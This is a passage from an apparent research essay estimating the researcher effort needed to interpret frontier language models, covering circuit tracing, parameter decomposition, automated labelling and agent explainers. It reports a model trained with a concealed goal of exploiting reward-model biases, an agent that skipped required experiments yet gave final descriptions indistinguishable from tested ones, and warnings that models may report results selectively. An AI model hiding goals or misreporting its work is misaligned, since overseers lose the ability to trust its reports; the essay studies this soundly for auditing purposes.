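Conversely, similar prompts can use different mechanisms. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect-object sentences depends heavily on the order of the names, while the circuit in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, depends more on smaller changes in wording. The circuits formed clear clusters, so explaining one prompt per cluster might be enough. But a researcher would have to trace many prompts to find the clusters, and the study covered only one narrow task. How to combine circuits for single prompts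 into one account of a task "is still unknown", according to Hanna and colleagues.

Another approach is to read the connections between features directly, without using prompts. In a cross-layer transcoder, part of the influence between two features depends on a weight that measures how closely the output of one matches what the other responds to. These global weights are the same for every prompt, so in principle they describe the whole model.

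In practice, most connections between features are hard to interpret. All the features share the residual stream, so almost every pair has some weight between them, even if they are never active together. With 30 million features, there are up to 450 trillion pairs. Researchers call the meaningless connections interference. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for saying the name of a game, many had no clear relation to games.

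They reduced the interference by taking into account how often features are active together:

adjusted weight from A to B = global weight × average of (A × B) / average of B

Here A and B are the two features' activations, averaged over a large body of text. If the global weight is 10 but the features are never active together, the adjusted weight is 0. If the global weight is 0.5 and A averages 4 when B is active (counting cases more heavily when B is stronger), the adjusted weight is 2. Many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense after this adjustment.

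However, the adjustment also hides inhibition. If one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so their adjusted weight is also 0. Such connections can be important. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer, and when this happens by mistake, the model may make up an answer. Global weights also leave out the influence that attention heads carry from one token to another.

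The method worked best on addition. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were easy to interpret. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" feed into features for saying a number that ends in 5. Explaining the 10,000 prompts one at a time would have taken 15 researcher-years.

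Researchers can test an addition feature on every possible input, which few other tasks allow. Even so, they had mislabelled many addition features when they relied on sample texts alone. For example, they mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5. They expect mislabelling to be a worse problem for something like refusals, where dozens of features may differ only slightly.

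### Goodfire's parameter decomposition

A third option is to look from the start for parts that are the same for every input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) further developed Sharkey's earlier method of splitting a network's parameters into components that add up to the original. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 small.

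One method divides a model's weight matrices, except those that convert tokens to numbers and back, into subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads from one direction in the activations and writes to another. For every input, a separate network estimates which subcomponents the model needs. It should be possible to remove the others in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. There are too many combinations to test, so during training an optimiser searches for the ones that change the output most. This guards against subcomponents that look unnecessary only because their effects cancel out.

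The method allowed for 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. The table compares the decomposed model with the original. The last column gives the point in training when the original performed as well as the decomposed model.

| What the model keeps | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original parameters | 2.71 | 100% |
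| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed ones, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the ones with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 scored 10% on the same measure while replacing only one layer, so 8 to 27% for a whole model is a good result, though the models are very different. But the subcomponents that the method labels unnecessary are not always safe to remove. When an optimiser searched for a damaging combination of them, the output changed moderately with 20 steps of search and broke down completely with 160. The researchers argue that a decomposition shouldn't necessarily withstand every such attack.

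The number of subcomponents in use stayed about the same when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original, whereas transcoders kept splitting their features as they grew. This is the most interesting result for effort estimates because, if it holds for larger models, researchers could get a count of a model's parts that isn't set by how many subcomponents they make available.

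Describing the 10,000 subcomponents at five minutes each would take about 0.4 researcher-years. The illustrative frontier model has about 15,000 times as many parameters. If the number of subcomponents grew in proportion to the number of parameters, which nobody has tested, describing them would take roughly 6,000 researcher-years.

The method also covers attention, which circuit tracing takes as given. The model's second attention layer uses 15 subcomponents to compute queries and 48 to compute keys, which together determine how much each token attends to the others. That makes 720 query-key pairs, few enough for a person to go through. Most of these subcomponents are spread over several heads, so studying the heads one at a time would reveal only fragments of them.

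The researchers also changed how the model predicts emoticons by editing its parameters by hand. But to explain particular behaviours, they still drew attribution graphs for single prompts. They expect their subcomponents to combine into a description of the whole model, but haven't yet produced one. In a post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they argue that their results cast doubt on the circuits found by most other methods, because searching for damaging combinations was important for identifying the parts that matter. The same post, as narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", though the published evidence for this so far comes from small models.

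### Is explaining single prompts enough for an audit?

Explaining one output can be enough if the problem shows up often. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to have the goal of exploiting known biases of reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. The model had also learned not to reveal this goal. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations the team tested, whatever the topic. When the team gave the model the same 100 texts without the conversation format, the feature was active on only one.

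A single good explanation could have revealed such a mechanism. In one conversation, the model wrote a poem and then added an unrequested rhyme about having written it, because it had learned from text that reward models score such rhymes highly. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability that it would begin such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%. But the team knew about the hidden goal beforehand, which made the features much easier to recognise.

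Explaining single outputs also suits investigations of something that has already gone wrong, since the investigators know which output to look at. *Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, describes a system of AI agents that answers questions about a model by following its attribution graphs. On three tasks meant to resemble safety work, including getting a model to reveal hidden knowledge, the system matched or outperformed methods that don't use the graphs.

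The argument against relying on single prompts is that an audit also has to justify confidence when it finds nothing. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problems with their method would provide only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed the relevant computation. More prompts would help find common mechanisms that the method can detect, but would do little to find mechanisms that it can't detect or that only a rare trigger activates. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a billion, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing it.

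## Does automation change which variable matters?

The effort formula counts researcher-years, but much of the work is repetitive, and language models can now do some of it. The work consists of inventing methods, running them on each unit of the model (such as a feature or a circuit), and checking the results. Inventing methods is the one-off effort, F, while the effort for the other two parts grows with the number of units.

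Automation cuts the running of methods most directly. If software does all of it, the formula splits in two:

computing bill = number of units × computing cost per unit

researcher-years = F + number of units × share that people check × time per check

The scaling variable then sets the computing bill, and it affects researcher-years only through the checking.

### The human-review limit

If people still have to check 1% of the units, human work falls at most 100-fold, even if automation handles the other 99%. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which has 12 million live entries, people would still have to check 120,000.

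| Share that people handle | Time for each | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 minutes | 500 |
| 5% | 5 minutes | 25 |
| 1% | 5 minutes | 5 |
| 1% | 1 day | 480 |

The last row assumes that the software couldn't explain the remaining 1% of entries, and that each takes a person a full day. Automation then saves only 4% of the original 500 researcher-years.

If automation saves the same proportion of effort in every model, the growth factor doesn't change, as with the reuse of circuits. The growth factor falls only if the share that people check shrinks as models get larger.

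People can check a smaller share of the labels if they only want to know how often the software is wrong. Checking 1,000 randomly chosen labels takes about two weeks and gives the error rate to within about 3 percentage points, whether there are a thousand features or a billion. But if the error rate is 20%, Sonnet's dictionary has 2.4 million wrong labels, and the sample doesn't show which ones.

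Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random share of machine-written explanations, such as 5%, without knowing which ones have already passed other checks. They worry that a single model could repeat the same mistake across every feature it labels, whereas human investigators are somewhat independent. They also suggest testing the software with planted features designed to fool it.

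### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). Labeling them by hand at five minutes per neuron would have taken about 13 researcher-years.

GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. A model then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

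Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly, and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the average score in one layer rose from 0.147 to 0.718 when the researchers searched for directions that were easy to explain instead of using individual neurons. The low scores were therefore partly due to choosing neurons as the unit to explain.

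The researchers listed several other limitations. A neuron may respond to something people have no word for. The explanations also don't show what a neuron is for, since a neuron that activates on full stops might predict a capital letter or count sentences. Because an explanation only describes a correlation, even an explanation that scores well could fail on unfamiliar text.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the labels more strictly. It checked whether a neuron was active on all text about the concept in its label and on no other text, and whether changing the neuron's activation changed how the model handled that concept. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect.

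The scores also fell steeply as the explained model got larger, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. They rose only slowly as the model writing the explanations became more capable, and GPT-4 still did worse than people. If a larger share of units is badly explained in larger models, the human work grows faster than the number of units. Better explainers reduce that share, so the outcome depends on whether they improve faster than the models they explain.

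### What does a label cost?

Later work moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, as in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). Other work, such as *NeuronScope* (2026), still focuses on neurons with several meanings. *NeuronScope* uses several agents, the first of which drafts broad explanations from the texts that activate a neuron most.

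By a rough calculation, a label costs about half a cent if a model reads 2,000 tokens of examples for each feature at $2 per million tokens and writes a 100-token label at $12 per million. Labeling the 12 million live entries for Sonnet's middle layer would then cost about $62,000, and labeling the 1.2 billion in the earlier 100-layer extrapolation would cost about $6.2 million. Scoring the labels could cost several times as much as writing them, because a model has to make predictions on further text. OpenAI called its own procedure "quite compute intensive".

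At $250,000 per researcher-year, human work on the middle layer alone would cost $125 million. If people spent five minutes checking each label they reviewed, checking one label in 2,000 would cost as much as producing all the labels by machine, and checking any more would make human review the larger expense.

### Agents that explain circuits

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether agents could explain circuits that had already been located. They used 84 small transformers whose inner workings are known because their designers derived them from short, readable programs. The circuits contain 163 heads and MLPs in total, about two each.

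For each part of the circuit, the agent looks at the part's activations and attention patterns, proposes what the part does, and then writes and runs an experiment that changes the part to test the proposal. If the proposal fails, the agent tries again, up to three times. It then assigns the part to one of five categories and describes what the whole circuit does. Two language models grade the descriptions, and the lower grade is used.

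| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts in the right category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of part descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Circuits whose task it identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Cost per circuit | $0.92 | $1.76 | $0.40 | self-hosted |

The category score is lenient, since an agent that always picked the most common category would get 44%. The descriptions are a harder test, on which even the best agents got little more than half the available credit.

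One of the transformers calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". An agent correctly found that an MLP detects each "x" and that an attention head combines the results. But the agent described the head as paying more attention to the "x" positions, when the head attends to all earlier positions equally and takes an average. The agent planned to switch off the head and see whether the output got worse. That would show that the head matters, but it couldn't distinguish the two explanations.

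The three strongest models usually proposed explanations that fitted their observations, and most failures came later, in testing. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments were weaker.

Agents may also skip testing if nobody requires it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without prescribing the steps. It identified the task as often as their own system did with the same model, but it ran an experiment on the network's internals in only 15 cases. In four, it inferred the answer from the example inputs and outputs without even loading the network. A reader of only the final descriptions could not tell these cases apart.

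The researchers also tested the agents on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. Claude described eight of the circuit's ten parts correctly and two partly correctly, while GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had been best at identifying tasks in the small transformers, got only one right and seven wrong. It often mistook signals that only correlated with the answer for causes of it. A good score on artificial circuits therefore doesn't justify leaving an agent's work on real ones unchecked.

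Even a small amount of remaining human work could cost more than the agents. In the earlier example, explaining a frontier model's billion skills at one a day took 4 million researcher-years. At $0.40 to $1.76 per circuit, agents would do it for $0.4 to $1.8 billion if the model's circuits were as easy as these tiny ones, which they surely aren't. If 1% of the circuits still needed a day of human work each, that would take 40,000 researcher-years and cost $10 billion.

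### Automated, but not amortised

Khan and colleagues gave their agents the circuits. Finding circuits is a separate task, which software has done for several years. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) describes this search as "automated, but not amortised", because each new behaviour requires a new search that reuses nothing from earlier ones.

MechRL uses reinforcement learning to train a small neural network to search for circuits. The network starts with 3,000 candidate connections between the parts of GPT-2 small and removes some at each step. It receives a reward for making the circuit smaller and a penalty if the circuit's predictions differ too much from the full model's. Khadka trained it on twelve behaviours, four variants each of the indirect-object task, the greater-than task and a task of completing Python function documentation, and then tested it on seven new behaviours, such as choosing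 a pronoun or completing an acronym.

Without further training, it found circuits for all seven behaviours. Earlier researchers had named 44 important parts across six of them, and its circuits contained 42 of these. However, at least four of the seven circuits had a faithfulness below 0.9, where 1 means that the circuit predicts exactly what the full model does. Another round of training on each new behaviour improved most of them.

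Khadka compared how many times each method has to run GPT-2 small. ACDC, an older method that tests connections one by one, needed an average of about 8,300 runs per behaviour. The trained network needed about 2,500, but training it had taken around 600,000. It would therefore have to find circuits for about 100 behaviours before its total fell below ACDC's. With the extra round of training, which takes 40,000 runs per behaviour, it would always need more runs than ACDC. ACDC also found smaller circuits for nine of the ten behaviours compared. Khadka claims only that a network can learn to search and apply what it learned to new behaviours, not that it reduces total computing.

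In the effort formula, amortising moves work from the effort per behaviour into F. That could matter a great deal for a model with millions of behaviours, but here it applies only to computing. A person still has to choose each behaviour, write example prompts and decide how to measure success. MechRL also doesn't interpret the circuits it finds.

The search itself may also scale badly. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, counting each head's three inputs separately, and the illustrative frontier model would have about 150 million, or 4,600 times as many. Each run would also need about 8,000 times as much computing. If the number of runs grew in proportion to the number of connections, finding one circuit would take about 37 million times as much computing. MechRL avoids some of this by considering only 3,000 candidates, but that is already too few for some behaviours in GPT-2 small,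 and Khadka left out induction because its circuit needed about 16,000.

### Has anyone tried a whole model?

No one appears to have published an attempt to reverse engineer a complete language model with agents, even one as small as GPT-2 small. The closest work is the test by Khan and colleagues. Each of their 84 transformers does only one task, so explaining its circuit comes close to explaining the whole network. But the agents didn't have to find the circuits, and the networks have little in common with a model that has learned thousands of things from ordinary text.

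Agents in late 2026 can sustain long projects. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to produce a computer-checked proof of the theorem, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. Mathematicians had taken months to verify the original 129-page proof, but a program could check every step of Claude's.

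### The comparison with software verification

Formal software verification is also a form of exhaustive analysis. Engineers write a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified on every permitted input, and a proof checker confirms each step. The standard example of the effort required is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025), seL4 had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or half a working day per line of code.

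Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). At the seL4 team's pace, writing that much would have taken 18,000 person-years.

However, the seL4 proof shows that the code does what its designers specified, whereas the new proofs show that 239 test programs built from the libraries end normally, without a crash or a memory error. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the new proofs apply to inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the computer. Machine-written proofs may also be much wordier than human ones. Even so, automation here removed nearly all the human labour per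 unit from a kind of work that used to take years.

Theorem's *lf-lean* describes another project that needed little human work, a verified translation of the 1,276 statements in a textbook. AI models translated 97% of them without help. People then solved six very hard ones in about two days, and the models finished the rest. Theorem, which also worked with Anthropic on the 123 libraries, estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years for the whole job. That is about 340 times the human time the project took, not counting the time spent building the system.

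Savings like these depend on the proof checker. It rejects any wrong step, so it doesn't matter how Claude arrived at a proof or whether anyone reads it. Most interpretability claims have no such check. No program can confirm that a feature represents "errors in code", or that an experiment was the right one to test a hypothesis. Even people find the second hard to judge. In Khan and colleagues' study, two human judges agreed closely on whether a description was correct, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored only 0.37 on whether an experiment properly tested the agent's hypothesis.

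A proof checker doesn't remove all the human work either. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. A flawless proof is of little use if it proves the wrong statement. Theorem avoided this problem by having software derive each specification from the original text. But a trained language model has no original to compare it with, and nobody knows how to write "this model never deceives its users" as a precise statement about its parameters.

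Some claims about models can be precise enough to check automatically. For example, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues wrote compact proofs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for a small transformer. Agents could presumably write many more such proofs, but the guarantees would still weaken as the proofs get shorter.

### Can an explanation nobody reads count as understanding?

Suppose agents produced a complete explanation of a frontier model, with a billion labelled features and all the connections between them. At five minutes per feature, reading it would take more than 40,000 researcher-years. One objection is that the explanation, like the model, would be too large to understand.

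Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a similar argument against software verification in the late 1970s. They argued that mathematicians trust a proof because other mathematicians read it, discuss it and use its ideas, and that nobody would do this with a long, tedious proof about a program. Gavran (2026) returns to this debate in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, now that AI writes so much code. He says that AI agents "leave a hole in our understanding" of the programs they write, and sees this as a reason to want other ways of ensuring the programs are correct.

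The reply is that people can use an explanation without reading all of it, by getting predictions from it and testing them. If it predicts that suppressing a certain group of features will make the model stop refusing a request, a researcher can suppress them and check whether the model still refuses. Engineers already rely on designs that no single person knows in full, as Filan pointed out about laptops. An explanation that kept making correct, surprising predictions would be useful even if it were too long for anyone to read.

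This reply works well when a test can confirm the answer, for example when the explanation names a prompt that makes the model reveal a password. But if the answer is that no such prompt exists, the person has to trust both the explanation and the agents that searched it. Barez and colleagues warn that language models may report positive results selectively or adapt an explanation to what they think the user wants to hear.

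Agents also may not need an explanation of a model's internals, because they can study the model just by trying prompts and reading the answers. Barez and colleagues report that current tools for looking inside models give such agents no clear advantage, although the *Circuit Oracle* results were somewhat more encouraging. If an agent can predict a model's behaviour equally well from the outside, good predictions alone don't show that its account of the internals is correct.

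## How far apart are the estimates, and which fits the record?

With an assumed baseline of 10 to 100 researcher-years for GPT-2 small, the total for the illustrative frontier model depends heavily on the scaling variable. The table uses a scaling exponent of 1, except at the top of the range for behaviours, where circuits also grow with the model.

| Effort grows in proportion to | Growth factor | Researcher-years |
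|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8.3 | 83 to 830 |
| MLP neurons | 313 | 3,100 to 31,000 |
| Features | 8.3 to 5,200 | 83 to 520,000 |
| Pairs of heads | 5,200 | 52,000 to 520,000 |
| Parameters | 8,065 | 81,000 to 810,000 |
| Distinct behaviours | 90 to 121,000 | 900 to 12 million |
| Complete paths | about 10^187 | too many to mean anything |

The low estimate for features assumes the same dictionary size for every layer of both models, and the high estimate assumes that both models compute with as many features as they can. The low estimate for behaviours assumes that rarer skills take up more parameters.

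Even without the paths, the highest total is about 145,000 times the lowest. A thousand researchers would need a month to do the lowest total, 83 researcher-years, and 12,000 years to do the highest, 12 million researcher-years.

Counting head pairs and counting parameters give similar totals only because of the dimensions chosen for the example. For Kimi K3, the growth factor is about 4,100 for head pairs and 22,600 for parameters.

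### Which inputs move the total most?

The next table changes one input at a time and compares the highest total with the lowest.

| Input | Range | Highest total divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling exponent, if effort grows with parameters | 0.5 to 1.5 | 8,065 |
| Scaling exponent, if effort grows with layers | 0.5 to 1.5 | 8.3 |
| Scaling variable, with an exponent of 1 | layers to parameters | 970 |
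| Standard of completeness, by share of skill use | 84% to 100% | 1,000 |
| Standard of completeness, by baseline | assumed baseline to ARC's standard | 780 to 7,800 |
| Baseline effort | 10 to 100 researcher-years | 10 |
| Parameter count | two estimates for GPT-5.5 | 6.5 |

The exponent affects the estimate more than anything else if effort grows with parameters, but very little if effort grows with layers. How complete the interpretation must be matters about as much as the scaling variable, though the row for ARC's standard relies on a guess that a 32-parameter network takes a week to interpret.

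The baseline is the easiest input to improve, because researchers could log their hours on GPT-2 small. But narrowing its range from tenfold to twofold would reduce the overall uncertainty by only a factor of five.

Multiplying all these ranges together would exaggerate the uncertainty, because some combinations make little sense. For instance, ruling out hidden behaviour requires following interactions between parts, so the low total for layers doesn't apply there.

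### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

One way to narrow the range is to examine how well methods from small models worked on a large one. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* using Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 560 times as many as GPT-2 small. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's seven authors, had argued in 2020 that effort would probably grow faster than linearly.

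"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" examines how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark with subjects from high school biology to accounting. It covers only how the model gets from the right answer to the right letter, not how it knows the answer. Smaller models in the family can't match answers to letters. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, which is close to chance, and the largest version did so 68% of the time.

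The team calculated how much each attention head and MLP directly added to the score of the right letter, compared with the average for A, B, C and D. Of Chinchilla's 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. Copying the activations of these 45 from one question into another with a different answer was enough to recover most of the model's performance on the first question.

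The 45 parts include 32 heads, which fall roughly into four groups. "Correct letter" heads attend to the right letter and copy it to the output. A second group attends to all the letters about equally, a third attends mostly to one fixed letter, and a fourth seems to amplify information already in the residual stream. Working backwards, the team found earlier heads that collect information from the text of the right answer and pass it to the correct letter heads.

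All three standard techniques carried over from small models: measuring direct contributions, looking at attention patterns and swapping activations. But the team had to redesign its software extensively for large models. That work is part of F in the effort formula.

The team had more trouble working out what information the heads use. A head's attention depends on how a query from the current position compares with a key from each earlier position. For the correct letter heads, the researchers could compress the queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance. They guessed that these dimensions represent a place in a list, such as "second item", and tested the guess by changing the questions.

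| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | no significant difference |
| Random letters instead of A to D | the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers instead of letters | Chinchilla did badly, and these heads seemed not to help |

The heads therefore seem to use both a general sense of list position and something specific to the letters A to D. The researchers wrote the heads' function as a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that the names in it were only roughly right. They also could not satisfactorily explain why the two parts with the largest direct contributions had much less effect when their activations were swapped. Most of the earlier circuit remained unexplored.

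Researchers got a similarly partial explanation in GPT-2 small, so Chinchilla's size may not be the cause. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the share of the copy-suppression head's behavior they could explain fell from 77% to between 30 and 40% when they kept only the part of the query they thought mattered. Working out exactly what a head responds to may be hard in a model of any size.

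### What past studies took

Very few studies report how long they took. The table lists some studies with different kinds of targets, and question marks show unknown values.

| Study | Model | Target | People | Time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's AlgZoo | 432 parameters | whole network | ? | ? | 5 of 16 neurons |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 124 million | indirect-object task | 5 authors | ? | 87% of the logit difference |
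| Copy suppression | GPT-2 small, 124 million | one head | 3 junior researchers | perhaps 10 weeks | 77% of the head's effect |
| OpenAI's weight-sparse models | small sparse transformers | three simple circuits | ? | about a researcher-day each | nearly complete for these tasks |
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 307,200 neurons | 10 authors | ? | 1 neuron in 300 explained well |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla, 70 billion | choosing the right letter | 7 authors | ? | 80% of positive direct contributions |
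| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, size unknown | one layer | ? | ? | at least 65% of the variance |
| Anthropic's circuit tracing | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size unknown | single prompts | ? | 1 to 2 hours, plus validation | insight for a quarter of prompts |

The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small took about 1,200 hours to explain, if the guess of ten weeks is right, while a prompt in Haiku takes about three. But the work on Haiku explains only one answer and uses a transcoder that other people had already trained, so the difference in hours doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are easier to explain.

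Author counts are also a poor measure of effort. The paper on GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit had 5 authors, and the interpretability paper on Chinchilla had 7. Chinchilla has 560 times as many parameters, so the scaling exponent by this measure would be about 0.05. But one person did most of the experiments on Chinchilla, while some of the other authors mainly gave advice.

Any growth in effort is also hard to see in published studies because researchers choose targets they can finish in one project. If a larger model is harder to explain, they can pick a simpler behaviour or explain less of it, and the paper still takes about the same amount of work. The growth would then appear as lower coverage, but the coverage figures in the table measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

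The wider literature has the same problem. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and finds that differences in design, goals and experimental settings make it hard to judge how well sparse autoencoders work. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers always state what fraction of a model they examined. That would help future comparisons, but a curve fitted to the existing studies would mostly measure changes in methods and targets.

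### Does a circuit grow with the model?

A few studies apply the same method to models of different sizes. They count a circuit's parts rather than researchers' hours, so they help estimate how effort scales only if circuits with more parts take more work to interpret.

Tigges and colleagues came closest to a proper test in their study of Pythia models. For each model, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, and they found that larger models tend to have larger circuits. However, circuit sizes fluctuated considerably during training, sometimes without any clear pattern.

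Circuits for simple copying seem to stay small. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found that models with up to 1 billion active parameters each relied on a circuit of only 3 to 6 heads to continue a repeated pattern. The share of heads with an identifiable specialised job stayed at about 17 to 19% in several of the models, although a related measure ranged from 5 to 27% among the largest ones.

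If 18% of heads were specialised in every model, GPT-2 small would have 26 specialised heads and the illustrative frontier model would have 1,800. Explaining one behaviour might take no more work in the larger model, but explaining every specialised head would take 69 times as much. This is evidence against the total for layers, which assumes that a layer with 100 heads takes no longer to explain than a layer with 12.

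In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the design of the attention heads matters more than model size. Every head in Pythia models has its own keys and values, while groups of heads share them in Qwen2.5 models. Venkatesh removed heads one by one, starting with the most important, until a model had lost 80% of its performance on a task.

| Heads removed | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
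|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object task | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | no circuit found | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalling facts | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither family shows a steady increase with size. The difference between the families is much larger. Venkatesh suggests that most frontier models may be easier to analyse than people assume, since they share keys and values in a similar way.

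The data don't fully support that conclusion. The two families also differ in training text and training method, and the paper gives two different numbers for fact recall in the smallest Qwen model (eight in the text, one in the table). More importantly, a task that fails when one head is removed isn't necessarily easy to explain. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for recalling facts is in the first layer, so removing it may damage information that every later layer needs.

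Post-training can matter too. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured how the circuits for resisting flattery were laid out in five Qwen models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The measure didn't rise or fall steadily with size, and seemed to depend more on how Alibaba had trained the models on human preferences.

### Is a single unit harder to interpret in a larger model?

The largest test of this question with human participants used image classifiers. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine models with 6.8 to 89 million parameters. They picked about 84 units at random from each model and collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 online workers. Of those responses, 76,000 passed all quality checks.

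For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then decided which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would give 50% correct answers. With natural photographs as examples, participants scored about 80% for every model, and the researchers found no practically relevant differences between models. Neither more parameters nor more training images made the units easier to interpret. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest model.

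The 80% came from the easiest version of the task, in which one of the two new images was among the most activating in the collection and the other was among the least. When the researchers used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, scores dropped sharply. With computer-generated examples instead of photographs, scores fell almost to chance. Participants had learned to recognise a unit's most extreme cases, but they didn't understand its behaviour in general.

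No one appears to have run the same test across a family of language models. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses a similar test, in which a language model reads five texts, four of which activate a certain dictionary entry, and has to find the one that doesn't. But the study used a single model with 135 million parameters.

Other results for language models point in different directions:

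- In the neuron-labelling study by Bills and colleagues, scores fell steeply as the explained model got larger.
- *SAIF* (2025) informally reports the opposite for dictionaries. A dictionary with about 16,000 entries gave almost no interpretable features for Gemma 2 2B, while even the smallest dictionaries worked well for two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.
- *Sparse Transformer* (2026) scored neurons in small models on a scale where chance is 0.5. Ordinary models scored 0.565 at the narrowest width and 0.667 at the widest. A model of that same width scored 0.866 when only a few of its neurons could be active at once.

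A model's design and the choice of unit therefore seem to affect interpretability more than size does, at least over the ranges researchers have tested.

### What constant difficulty would mean for the total

If a unit takes the same work in every model, total effort grows in proportion to the number of units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, or $3.60 per unit. At that price, testing every MLP neuron would cost about $130,000 for GPT-2 small and $41 million for the illustrative frontier model, 313 times as much.

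It would also pay only for a test of whether people can recognise what activates each neuron, not for an explanation of how the neurons work together. Even if each neuron were equally hard to understand in both models, the work of explaining their interactions could grow rapidly. The number of failures would grow too. If people misunderstood 20% of the neurons in each model, that would be about 7,400 in the small one and 2.3 million in the large one.

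The vision study also covers only a 13-fold range of sizes. If the work per unit grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.1, it would rise by 29% over that range, which would be easy to miss. But it would be 2.5 times as high in the illustrative frontier model as in GPT-2 small.

So far, the record best fits an estimate based on features or behaviours, with the work per feature or behaviour staying constant or rising slowly. It gives little support to an exponent of 1.5 for parameters, which would mean 90 times as much work per parameter in the large model. But most of this evidence comes from simple tasks, and it gives almost no information about how many features or behaviours there are. The plausible totals still range from about a thousand researcher-years to millions.

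### A study that could measure the exponent

One team would have to measure the exponent by explaining the same behaviours in models of increasing size, using one method and one standard of completeness, and recording the hours spent on each model. The models should share a design, a tokenizer and training text. Including both ordinary and mixture-of-experts models, for example, would confuse the results, because changing an activation in a mixture-of-experts model can change which experts later layers use.

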